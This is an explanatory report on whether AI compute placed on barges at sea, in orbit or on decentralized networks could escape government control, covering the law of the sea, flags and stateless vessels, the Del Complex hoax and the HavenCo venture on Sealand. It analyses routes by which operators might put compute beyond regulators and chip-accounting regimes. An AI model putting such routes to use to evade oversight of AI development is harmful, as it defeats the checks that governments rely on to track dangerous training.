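# Compute Beyond National Territory: Data Centers at Sea, in Orbit and on Decentralized Networks

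## Jurisdiction and what escaping it would require

Compute is processing capacity for running or training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all of it is in data centers on land, within a state's borders, where that state's officials can enter with a court order. A few companies and enthusiasts have instead put computers at sea or in orbit, in places where no state is sovereign, or spread computing work over networks of independently owned machines that no single firm operates. Some hope to save money by using cold water for cooling or near-constant sunlight for power, but another recurring hope is that no government would have authority over such computers.

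Whether a data center outside national territory would escape jurisdiction is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one. Suppose a barge full of AI chips is stationed 300 nautical miles from the nearest coast, in waters that no state owns. International law separates the question of who can order the operators to switch the machines off from the question of what happens if they refuse, and it is easy to answer one and overlook the other.

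### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and conduct. The Restatement (Fourth) of US foreign relations law, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute in 2018, divides it into three kinds (quoted in Ryngaert 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to a person, thing or act. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, which for a computer means arresting the operator, seizing the hardware, boarding the vessel or cutting the power.

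The limits on prescribing law are loose. On the Restatement's account, a state may make law for anything with which it has a "genuine connection", and *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle 2024) lists the connections that most lawyers accept. The most obvious is territory, but the barge is outside every state's territory. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so if a Delaware company owns the barge and a German engineer runs it, the United States and Germany each have a claim. A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its territory, which gives Brazil a claim if software on the barge drains Brazilian bank accounts. Harm to a state's nationals or a threat to its security can also support a claim, and any state may legislate against a short list of universal crimes such as piracy and genocide. Finally, a ship on the high seas falls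 under the state whose flag it flies, and a satellite under the state that registered it. In this example, the United States, Germany, Brazil and the flag state may therefore all make law for the barge.

Scholars dispute how far these connections extend. Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough to count, giving the example of a foreign transaction linked to the United States only because an American bank cleared the dollars. Criddle goes further, arguing that a state violates other peoples' right to self-determination when it imposes rules on them that they never accepted. But this argument protects peoples that govern themselves within their own territory. A barge's operators are not such a people, so they would probably gain little from the argument unless their home state raised the complaint for them.

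Enforcement is far more tightly bounded. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The court also held that this does not stop a state from using its courts at home to deal with acts that took place abroad. The facts make the distinction plain. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and when the steamer put in at Constantinople the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. Turkey had no power over the water where the ships met. It had power over the port. (Treaties have since reserved collision cases for the flag state and the accused's own state, but the general point about acts abroad survives.)

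An operator that leaves all national territory gives up the protection of a territorial state as well as its control. *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains that international lawyers class the high seas and outer space as *res communis*, areas that no state can place under its sovereignty. The ban on enforcing laws abroad exists to protect the state on whose soil the foreign agents would be acting. Where there is no such state, that protection is missing, and a barge relies on its flag to shield it from boarding.

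A state can therefore lawfully regulate something it cannot physically reach. In March 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, fined the American message board 4chan a total of £520,000, most of it for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's legal ground, given in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), was that any company providing an online service to people in the United Kingdom must comply with UK law. 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reported that the site had not paid Ofcom's earlier fines.

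4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the suit but remarked that Ofcom would probably have to collect its money in the United States, where courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes these remarks approvingly, but the judge did not decide whether 4chan's constitutional arguments are correct. Still, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts get in the way, there comes a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money."

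Ofcom can still ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Byrne expects users to get around any block with a VPN, a service that disguises where they are connecting from. Even a perfect block would cut the server off from British readers and money but leave it running in America.

### The argument for escape

People hoped that computing could escape government control long before AI chips existed. In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments that cyberspace "does not lie within your borders." Krishnamurthy describes the view that prevailed among states and scholars, that territorial law applies online as it does offline because practically all of the internet's infrastructure, and all of its users, are on the territory of some state.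 That argument depends on where the hardware is, so moving it out to sea or into orbit is, in effect, an attempt to make Barlow's claim true.

Spelled out, the argument that such compute would escape every state needs four premises:

1. No state is sovereign over the place where the compute runs.
2. No state has any other legal claim over it, whether through nationality, effects, registration or some other connection.
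3. No state can enforce its will through people, money, communication links or force.
4. The compute can keep running without support from shore.

If all four hold, no state can turn the machine off. No state is sovereign over the high seas, but the rest doesn't follow from that. In the barge example, four states have legal claims even though the barge is outside every state's territory.

A state can also have a legal claim that it cannot enforce. In Ofcom's view, Britain has the right to regulate 4chan, but it cannot collect any money from the site. A venture might therefore be subject to several states' laws and still stay out of reach, so the legal premises are not strictly necessary for escape in practice. They matter because a legal claim makes enforcement easier. A state with a claim can use its own courts, freeze a bank account and ask other governments for help, while a state without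 one has to find a pretext or openly break the law.

The premise about shore support is the enforcement premise applied over a longer period. If the barge needs fuel every month, the state that controls the fuel dock can stop the computers without sending anyone near them. A state that controls the supply of spare parts, or the cable or satellite link that carries the barge's traffic, can do the same.

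The argument has to hold against every state, so it fails if even one of the nearly two hundred has an effective means of control. Later sections test its premises against the law of the sea, space law, the engineering, and the ventures people have tried.

### Beyond every state, sheltered by one, or costly to reach

People use "beyond the law" to describe at least three very different situations. In the first, no government could stop the compute even if it were determined to. In the second, one state could stop it but instead protects it from other states. In the third, some government could stop it and would like to, but hasn't found the effort worthwhile.

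4chan is a case of shelter. Britain cannot enforce its law against the company because American courts stand in the way. But the company, its people and its servers are all in the United States, where the authorities can act against them whenever American law allows. A sheltered operator has exchanged many potential regulators for one, and depends on that one not changing its policy.

Most of Ofcom's other unpaid fines appear to remain unpaid because of the cost of collecting them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totaling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom gets a judgment and sends in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private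 specialists to find out who owns what, and then needs a foreign court willing to recognize a British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register asks for little information. The providers are still within the power of the states where their owners live and their servers run.

How much a government will spend on enforcement also depends on how serious it considers the offence. No regulator will spend millions to recover a £50,000 fine. A government that believed an offshore computer was helping somebody attack its power grid would spend far more, and would use stronger means than debt collection. A record of unpaid fines is therefore good evidence that small offenders can be too expensive to pursue, but weak evidence that an operator would be out of reach in a case that a state took seriously.

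### What AI compute consists of, and why governments watch it

Whether compute could run without support from shore depends on what the hardware needs. The core component is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic used in AI, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, wired together so closely that they work as one machine. They need a steady supply of electricity, and because practically all of it turns into heat, they need cooling to match. They also need network links to each other and to the outside world, so that users can send them work. Parts fail, so people need physical access to replace them.

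*Google Omaha*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of about 199,000 H100s, draws 237 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $9.0 billion. That is roughly 1.2 kilowatts for each H100's worth of capacity, about what a small heater uses when running continuously. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have more than four times the capacity and draw 395 megawatts.

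Large data centers are difficult to hide, which is one reason governments have taken an interest in them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms or trained models that also go into AI, partly because large sites are detectable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them with satellite images and permit records. Where the chips inside are unknown, Epoch AI can sometimes infer the power supply from the cooling equipment visible from above. Compute is also excludable, since a seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, which is impossible with a file already on the internet. It is quantifiable, as a count of chips or of arithmetic operations. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority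 of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

Governments already use these properties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A US order also required developers and cloud companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but it lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European and American reporting rules both rely on companies' self-reported figures and include no independent technical means of checking them.

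*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that states that host compute are better placed to impose rules on it than states that must reach abroad, because other states may contest enforcement across a border. Governments enforcing an international agreement would also need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out secret and dangerous AI projects if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A large cluster that no inspector could visit would leave that accounting incomplete, whatever its owners were using it for.

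All of this works best for big installations. Sastry and colleagues concede that a single copy of a trained model can run on relatively little hardware, and that detecting which computers are running it is extremely difficult. Ansari adds that more efficient algorithms and methods for spreading training over many sites are weakening the link between dangerous capability and one large, visible building. A venture's chances therefore depend heavily on how much compute it wants to move. Training a leading model offshore would mean floating or launching something on the order of the Omaha site, including its power and cooling, while keeping one existing model running might take no more than a few racks.

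## Ships, platforms and stateless vessels in the law of the sea

A barge's legal position depends on its distance from land and whether it counts as a ship. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) divides the ocean into zones measured from the coast and gives states different powers in each. The United States has not ratified the convention. But according to Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*, the United States observes most of it, including its rules on flags and boarding, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

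### Outward from the coast

The territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, and the coastal state is sovereign over its water, its seabed and the air above. This gives the state control over moored platforms, drifting barges and ships. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through peacefully, but the right does not cover a data center that stays in place.

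The exclusive economic zone comes next and extends to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state has specific powers there rather than full sovereignty. The most important for a data center is the exclusive right, under Article 60, to authorize and regulate the construction, operation and use of artificial islands and of installations with an economic purpose. The coastal state's customs, tax, health, safety and immigration laws can apply on board. A company that wants to run a commercial data center on a platform moored 150 miles out therefore needs the coastal state's permission, much as it would on land.

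Article 58 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies most of the high-seas rules on ships in the exclusive economic zone. A ship there therefore remains under its flag state's jurisdiction, and the coastal state can act mainly to protect its natural resources and the environment.

A drifting barge could count as either a ship or an installation. Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*, notes that the convention does not define "installation", although the negotiators tried several times to agree on a definition. The classification of mobile craft may depend on whether the unit has its own propulsion, how it operates and what activity the rule in question regulates. The same hull can be a platform under one treaty and a vessel under another. A barge that stays in one place for years running servers looks much like an installation. If it also draws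 its power from the wind or waves, the coastal state has a further claim, because Article 56 gives it sovereign rights over energy production in its exclusive economic zone.

US law has its own test for what counts as a vessel. Balloun (2010), in *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads*, applied it to seasteads, permanent dwellings or platforms at sea that are meant to govern themselves. Balloun concluded that a free-floating seastead would very likely count as a vessel, even without an engine, and so come under US maritime jurisdiction, while a platform fixed to the seabed generally would not. This was a problem for the Seasteading Institute, which promotes such settlements and preferred floating designs because they could move away from a state that claimed the area. The US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a vessel in 2013, in a case about a floating home, so Balloun's conclusion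 is now less secure.

Beyond 200 nautical miles from the coast, the water is high seas, but a coastal state may still have rights over the seabed. Those rights cover its continental shelf, the submerged extension of its landmass, which under Article 76 can reach 350 nautical miles from the coast and in some places farther. Article 80 applies the economic zone's platform rules to the shelf. A platform standing on the seabed 300 nautical miles out may therefore need a coastal state's permission, even though no state controls the water around it. McDonough Monroy, who researches the law of the sea at Ghent University, does not consider this an obstacle for floating structures. A barge chained to the shelf is a harder case because the articles on platforms don't mention moorings.

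Article 87 of the convention grants states freedoms on the high seas, including navigation and the construction of artificial islands and other installations. A company that builds a platform there therefore relies on the freedom of some state, and McDonough Monroy reads the convention as placing the platform under the jurisdiction of the state that deploys it. A ship, or a barge that counts as one, comes under the jurisdiction of its flag state.

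The convention provides for ships that belong to no state but has no equivalent provision for platforms. An operator would probably gain little from this gap. The flag state's exclusive jurisdiction keeps foreign officers off a ship on the high seas, and the owner of a platform that belongs to no state has nothing similar to invoke.

### What a flag provides and what it costs

Any state may register ships, and Article 92 puts a registered ship under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state while it is on the high seas. Under Article 110, a foreign warship may board it only on reasonable suspicion of one of five grounds: piracy, slave trading, unauthorized broadcasting (a rule aimed at pirate radio), having no nationality, or secretly having the same nationality as the warship. Training an AI model is not one of these grounds, even if other governments believe the model is dangerous, but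 states can agree on further grounds by treaty.

A ship's foreign flag can protect its officers from prosecution in other countries. After undersea cables in the Baltic were damaged in December 2024, Finnish prosecutors charged officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands. A Finnish court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The dismissal left the Finnish state liable for €192,722 of the defendants' legal costs, according to the National Maritime Foundation's *Statelessness and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*.

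A flag may also shield a ship from some of other states' laws. In the M/V *Norstar* case (2019), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled against Italy for applying its criminal law to a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. Spain had arrested the ship in port at Italy's request. The tribunal held that other states may not extend their laws to a foreign ship's lawful activities on the high seas. *Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023) argues that the ruling relied heavily on the *Lotus* judgment, even though the flag state lost that case. The ruling gives a flag more effect than the usual reading, followed by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which reserves only boarding and seizure to the flag state and lets other states make law for the ship. If the tribunal's reasoning covers computing, a flag would weaken Brazil's claim over the barge in the earlier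 example. It seems much less likely to stop the United States from regulating a Delaware company that owns the barge.

In return for this protection, the operator accepts the flag state's law. Article 94 requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships, including by having them surveyed, making sure the master and crew are qualified, and investigating serious accidents. These duties have little to do with what a ship's computers do, but the flag state may legislate on that too.

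Owners can choose their flag state. Many pick a flag of convenience by registering in a state with light rules and few other ties to the owner, and most of the world's merchant tonnage sails under such flags. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define one. When Guinea argued in the M/V *Saiga* (No. 2) case that it need not recognize a ship's nationality without such a link, the same tribunal rejected the argument. A government that suspects poor supervision can report the ship to the flag state, which must then investigate. A barge owner could therefore choose a permissive registry, as a tanker owner does.

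### Ships without a flag

An operator who wants to avoid every state's law can leave a ship unregistered, but ships also become stateless in less deliberate ways. Under Article 92, other states may treat a ship that switches between flags for convenience as having no nationality. A ship can also be treated as stateless when its claimed flag state denies or cannot confirm its nationality. When the US Coast Guard boarded the tanker *Skipper* on December 10, 2025, the ship appeared to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denied it. *USA v. Marin* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) concerned a speedboat whose nationality Ecuador said it could neither confirm nor deny. The Coast Guard treated the boat as stateless, arrested two men and removed over 1,000 kilograms of cocaine.

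Article 110 allows a warship to board a vessel and check its papers if it reasonably suspects the vessel is stateless. But lawyers disagree about what the warship's crew may do next, and Addleshaw Goddard describes two positions. Under the "Any State Theory", any state may enforce its own law on the vessel. Under the "Nexus State Theory", the enforcing state needs some further link to the vessel, such as the nationality of the crew or the owner.

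The best-known statement of the Any State Theory is *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Coast Guard had found about 57,000 pounds of marijuana on the *Four Roses*, a boat 300 miles from Florida. The boat had no nationality, all nine crewmen were foreigners, and there was no evidence that the drugs were meant for the United States. The court still upheld the convictions. It called stateless vessels "international pariahs" and reasoned that freedom of navigation belongs to ships sailing under a state's flag, so boarding a ship without one violates no right and does not interfere with any other state's authority.

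Two other American appeals courts, the Second Circuit and the Ninth Circuit (1995), have taken the same view. Norris defends it in *International Law Studies* with the principle, drawn from *Lotus*, that states may do whatever international law does not forbid.

Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) quotes H.E. Anderson III, who thinks the American conclusion does not follow. Even if international law does not protect a stateless vessel, that alone does not authorize whoever reaches it first to seize it. The people on board also still have nationalities, and Maritimes Crimes notes that their home states keep jurisdiction over them and may complain if the boarding state's treatment of them violates international law. This weakens Balloun's argument that states can search and seize such vessels with impunity because nobody has standing to object.

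American rulings are better evidence of what American courts will accept than of what international law permits. The *Marino-Garcia* court believed that commentators unanimously supported it, but commentators are now divided. Human Rights at Sea's *Stateless Vessels* (2021) found very few court decisions on what a state may do after boarding. Just Security describes state practice as divided and concludes that both positions remain legally supportable.

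For the operator of an unflagged barge, though, the dispute may not matter much. Even under the Nexus State Theory, the states whose nationals own and run the barge have the link they need to exercise jurisdiction. The United States, whose navy can reach every ocean, holds the Any State Theory and acts on it.

### Declaring the platform a state

A more ambitious operator might try to become the flag state itself. The usual test of statehood, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. An operator can make a barge appear to meet these criteria by giving it a resident crew and a written constitution.

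Territory is an obvious weak point in the barge's claim to statehood. Article 60 denies artificial islands the status of islands, so they get no territorial sea of their own. Article 89 makes any state's claim of sovereignty over the high seas invalid, so even if the barge were a state, it could not claim the water it occupies. Its founders could claim only the hull, but a hull is normally either a ship, which gets its nationality from an existing state, or an installation, which on McDonough Monroy's reading falls under the jurisdiction of the state that deploys it. A crew that goes home every few months would also be hard to count as a permanent population.

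International lawyers have long argued over whether recognition creates a state or only acknowledges one that already exists, but in either case a new state needs other states to deal with it. Governments have been unwilling to treat platforms at sea as states. No state has recognized Sealand, for instance, a wartime platform in the North Sea whose occupants declared it independent. McDonough Monroy attributes this reluctance to the principle that the high seas are common to all states.

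A barge flying a flag invented by its crew would have no more protection from a warship than a barge flying no flag. *Molvan v. Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948), a British ruling on which the Eleventh Circuit relied, limited freedom of the sea to ships entitled to fly the flag of an accepted member of the community of states. Balloun takes the case to mean that a government may treat a ship as stateless if it does not recognize the state whose flag the ship flies.

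### The Del Complex barge

At the end of October 2023, in the same week that President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, Del Complex announced the "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster", a planned solar-powered barge that would carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in international waters. The barge would have its own security force and operate as a sovereign state, and the company cited both the law of the sea convention and the Montevideo criteria in support. At the $30,000 per chip quoted in the press, the accelerators alone would have cost $300 million.

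The barge did not exist, and Del Complex was almost certainly an art project. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* reported that Del Complex was not a real AI company. It called itself an "alternate reality corporation", used pictures on its website that appeared to be AI-generated, and sold clothing and NFTs (digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain). Its supposed researcher Sterling Crispin, who promoted the project, is a conceptual artist and software engineer, according to Art Blocks' *Sterling Crispin*. He answered Vice's questions in character and never told the reporter outright that the project was art.

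Many people believed Del Complex's barge was real. The announcement had over 2.2 million views when Vice wrote about it. TweakTown's *This AI platform floats in the ocean as 'sovereign nation state'* presented the barge as a real product. Vice also named Tom's Hardware among the outlets that were fooled, although the current text of Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* says that the company doesn't seem to be real. The same article shows the well-known programmer John Carmack asking Del Complex a technical question about its power supply. The project is therefore evidence that people find the idea appealing and plausible, but not that anyone can build it.

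McDonough Monroy also believed the company was real, but the legal analysis applies equally to an imaginary barge. If the barge is an artificial island, it falls under the jurisdiction of the state from which Del Complex operates. If it is a ship, it falls under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. McDonough Monroy writes that without a flag it would "undoubtedly" be open to enforcement by every state, but state practice is too divided to support that certainty. The article ends by suggesting that Del Complex might do better to register its barges in a country that shares its outlook.

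### The same barge under three arrangements

Suppose somebody built the barge and stationed it beyond every continental shelf, and that it counted as a ship.

Any state's warship could board a data center barge that flew no flag. Article 110 entitles a ship to compensation if the suspicion behind a boarding proves unfounded, but here the suspicion that the barge had no nationality would be correct. To do more than board, the state would need a law of its own that the operators had broken. The *Marino-Garcia* convictions rested on a drug statute that expressly covered vessels without nationality, and the *Skipper* seizure on a judge's warrant for possible violations of US law. A government that wanted to prosecute people for training a model on an unflagged barge would likewise need a law that covered doing so. It could pass one, so the operators would be protected only until it did.

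The barge would be much safer under a flag of convenience, because no foreign navy could lawfully board it merely for what its computers were doing unless the flag state agreed or a treaty allowed it. This is the best legal position available to a private operator at sea, but it depends on the protection of one state.

A vessel keeps this protection only while it is registered. Some large registries have struck off tankers that carry sanctioned oil, at the request of the governments that imposed the sanctions. A barge struck off like this would be stateless until another registry accepted it. Replacement flags exist, and the Australian Naval Institute's *Dealing legally with the shadow fleet* notes that most tankers in this trade still have a formal registration, which limits what other states can do to them. But changing flags repeatedly can expose a ship to seizure. According to the National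 Maritime Foundation, India has seized tankers on the ground that they could be treated as ships without nationality.

A flag also gives less protection to an operator who has broken the law closer to shore. Under Article 111, a coastal state's ships may chase a foreign ship from the state's waters onto the high seas if they first signal it to stop and then pursue it without interruption. They must stop once the foreign ship reaches the territorial sea of its own state or a third state. The barge need not have entered coastal waters itself, because the article also covers boats that use a larger vessel as their mother ship. If the barge's supply boat smuggled accelerators out of a port, the coast guard could chase the boat and arrest the barge on the same authority.

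Finally, the flag state might agree to let another country board. Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction, and the shipowner cannot veto how the state uses it. In *United States v. Streifel* (1981), which the Eleventh Circuit cites, American officers got Panama's permission before boarding a Panamanian vessel on the high seas. The court still required reasonable suspicion, but that requirement came from US constitutional law. A flag state can also limit its consent, for example by allowing a search but refusing to hand over the crew.

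How readily a flag state would agree depends on what it stands to lose. A small state that earns modest registry fees is unlikely to risk a quarrel with a major trading partner over one barge. Article 96 gives complete immunity on the high seas to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. To obtain that immunity, the operator would have to put the barge into a government's service.

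## HavenCo on Sealand, the data haven that was built

An operator who can't get an established government's protection might look for a very small government instead. HavenCo has come closer than any other venture to a full trial of this idea. A group of mostly American entrepreneurs launched the hosting company in 2000 with servers on Sealand, a wartime platform in the North Sea whose occupants call it an independent country. HavenCo's customers were to answer only to Sealand's law, which would forbid very little. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs what happened from unsealed British government files, company documents and the founders' own accounts.

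### From privacy loophole to political cause

A data haven is a place that offers hosting free of other states' rules on data. In the 1970s, governments worried about large databases of personal information passed privacy laws that covered databases within their borders. Some owners responded by moving their data, and an association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to relocate its database to Luxembourg. The earliest use of "data haven" that Grimmelmann found is in a 1976 US government report, as part of a warning that agencies might escape disclosure rules by keeping their records with bodies the rules didn't cover. Two years later Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, wrote a spoof feasibility study for a data store modeled on Swiss banking. He predicted that small countries would offer data havens much as they offered tax havens. Many countries eventually restricted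 the export of personal data to places with weaker privacy laws.

Science fiction writers took up the idea, and so did the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers in the early 1990s who believed that widespread encryption would make government limits on speech unenforceable. The term "data haven" had originally referred to evading laws that protected individuals, but the cypherpunks saw data havens as a good way to protect individuals from laws.

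HavenCo's founders came out of this movement. Sean Hastings, a programmer, had started a data haven company on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. He met Ryan Lackey, who would soon drop out of MIT, at a cryptography conference there in 1998. They decided Anguilla was unsuitable because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could shut a company down. They considered Pacific islands, and building their own land on an underwater ridge about a hundred miles from San Diego, before settling on Sealand.

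### Why Britain left Sealand alone

Britain built the platform, then called Roughs Tower, in 1942 as an antiaircraft fort. It is a 120-by-50-foot deck on two hollow concrete legs, about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran a pirate radio station, took it over after the government abandoned it. In September 1967 he declared it a principality with himself as prince. British territorial waters then extended only three miles.

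The government wanted Bates out and offered him £5,000 to leave, but he asked for £90,000. Royal Marines were waiting to occupy the fort as soon as he left, until the newspapers found out about them. The government's lawyers advised that a civil suit for possession would probably fail because no court had jurisdiction, but that English criminal law applied to British citizens on the fort.

In May 1968, Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy, creating a chance to test the advice about criminal law. The authorities summoned Roy Bates to court the next time he came ashore, and prosecutors charged both men under the Firearms Act. In October the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the act applied only within the ordinary territorial limits. The judge said Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to carry a gun in Istanbul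 or Buenos Aires, but he did not think it had done so.

The court decided only how far one British statute extended. It didn't say that Britain lacked jurisdiction to make law for the platform, and Parliament could have closed the gap with a short act. Sealand's supporters often cite the ruling as proof of independence, but Grimmelmann reads it more narrowly, and the judge's own example supports his reading.

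Officials had already drafted one. But according to the minutes, a Cabinet Office meeting on November 5, 1968 concluded that Bates was doing no actual harm, that the Ministry of Defence had no use for the fort, and that nothing justified force or special legislation. The ministry still kept plans for retaking the platform with a frigate or helicopters, and was making such plans as late as 1983.

Sealand's claim to be a state also failed in a German court. Alexander Achenbach, a German associate of Bates, asked the city of Aachen to end his German citizenship because he was now a citizen of Sealand. The city refused, and the Administrative Court of Cologne upheld the refusal in May 1978. The court held that Sealand had no territory because an artificial platform was not part of the earth's surface. It also found that Sealand's citizens had no communal life, since they had acquired their nationality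 to pursue private interests elsewhere. Finally, it held that a state had to provide for its people's needs, such as education and subsistence, and that Sealand offered little beyond plans for casinos and entertainment.

Grimmelmann finds the point about territory debatable, because people have lived on the platform for decades. The point about population is much harder to answer. The court accepted that 30 to 40 people lived on Sealand permanently, but the real number has almost always been four or fewer.

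On October 1, 1987, Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside them. The Bates family says Sealand was already sovereign by then, but no government has ever recognized it. The first premise of the argument for escape is that no state is sovereign over the place, and that had been false for more than twelve years when HavenCo launched. Britain could have applied its law to HavenCo at any time.

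### What HavenCo promised and what it built

Investors had put about $1 million into HavenCo. Its business plan forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. Its chairman went further and predicted annual profit of $50 million to $100 million by then, according to *Welcome to Sealand. Now Bugger Off* (Garfinkel, 2000), the *Wired* cover story that made the company famous.

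HavenCo told customers that it could resist a government that wanted their data. Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (2011) describes three lines of defense. The first was Sealand's sovereignty, followed by guards with machine guns and server rooms filled with nitrogen, which nobody could enter without breathing equipment. If all that failed, the staff would switch off the server, perhaps destroy it, and refund the customer. This last step is an odd defense against censorship, because a government that only wanted some material taken offline would get what it wanted.

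Britain could also cut the platform's connections, so HavenCo planned links to several countries, with satellites as a backup. The founders told investors that in the worst case they would accept British jurisdiction and run an ordinary British hosting company. They registered HavenCo to do business in England.

Three years later Lackey, who had left the company by then, told an audience at a hacker conference what had happened. According to the slides, *HavenCo* (Lackey, 2003), the network provider Winstar didn't deliver the main link in time for the launch. Until the winter, HavenCo relied on one satellite terminal with a speed of 128 kilobits per second, about as fast as a good home connection of the time, and didn't tell the public. In January 2001 it got a better connection, which ran over leased lines from London to an office building on the shore at Felixstowe and then by radio to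 the platform. Then Winstar went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and the link was down for more than two months. A satellite connection restored some service within a week, but it was so slow that many customers left.

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them online casinos. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost about ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, and the cheapest plan was $750 a month. HavenCo told visiting reporters that servers filled one of the platform's legs, but all the equipment fitted into five mostly empty racks on another level. The nitrogen was also a myth. By the summer of 2001 the company was covering its day-to-day costs, but only because it wasn't paying salaries.

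HavenCo also owed Sealand large sums under their original agreement. Michael Bates was now both Sealand's regent and HavenCo's chief executive, so for a while nobody pressed for the money. In late 2001 an adviser to the family became involved and argued that HavenCo was bad for Sealand's image. The following year a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from legally purchased DVDs, lending each disc to one viewer at a time. The family refused, fearing that the United States would pressure Britain, which would in turn pressure Sealand, and Lackey decided to leave.

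In November 2002 the two sides agreed that Sealand would take over HavenCo, issue the shares that investors had never received, and repay its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within five days, kept servers he owned, and never paid the $220,000 he was owed. He called the result a nationalization. Michael Bates disputes this account and says he too put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

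Lackey was claiming money from HavenCo and setting up a competing service, so he is hardly a neutral witness. He is more believable about the bad connections, empty racks and lost sales, because admitting them embarrassed him too.

### Governing through intermediaries

A government can act against a server beyond its reach through the businesses that the server depends on. Banks, payment companies and internet providers have offices, staff and licenses on land, so they usually obey a court order from the state where they operate. Once they withdraw their services, the server may keep running, but its owner can't get paid or can't reach users. Ofcom can similarly ask a court to order payment firms to stop serving a website.

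Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu use HavenCo to illustrate this in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). As Grimmelmann summarizes their account, HavenCo begins by defying all governments and ends up humbled by national power over intermediaries, especially banks.

The part of the explanation about banking fits the record well. HavenCo offered its customers no way to take payments, so a gambling site had to incorporate and open a bank account in another country. It then usually bought its hosting there too. Lackey concluded that sovereignty is worth little without banks and other commercial services.

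HavenCo depended on internet providers, and this shaped its rules from the start. It banned spam and corporate sabotage as well as child pornography, a policy that Garfinkel reports came from Avi Freedman, one of the main investors. Although the company was supposed to be beyond the reach of governments, it was to host nothing that might provoke the police or internet providers into shutting down its connections on the mainland.

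But Grimmelmann reports no case in which a government ordered a bank or network provider to drop HavenCo. A telecoms company's bankruptcy damaged HavenCo's network links more than any state did. Governments never had to press these intermediaries, because the ordinary requirements of doing business, such as having a bank account, kept most customers on land, and the fear of pressure kept HavenCo cautious.

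Jonathan Zittrain, another internet-law scholar, makes a similar argument about internet providers and adds that customers remain under the jurisdiction of the places where they live. This applies to the kind of customer HavenCo most wanted. Garfinkel's article imagined a construction company in Berlin that kept its email on Sealand. When a court official came for the messages, the executives would say they didn't have them. But a court with power over the company can order it to fetch the data and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

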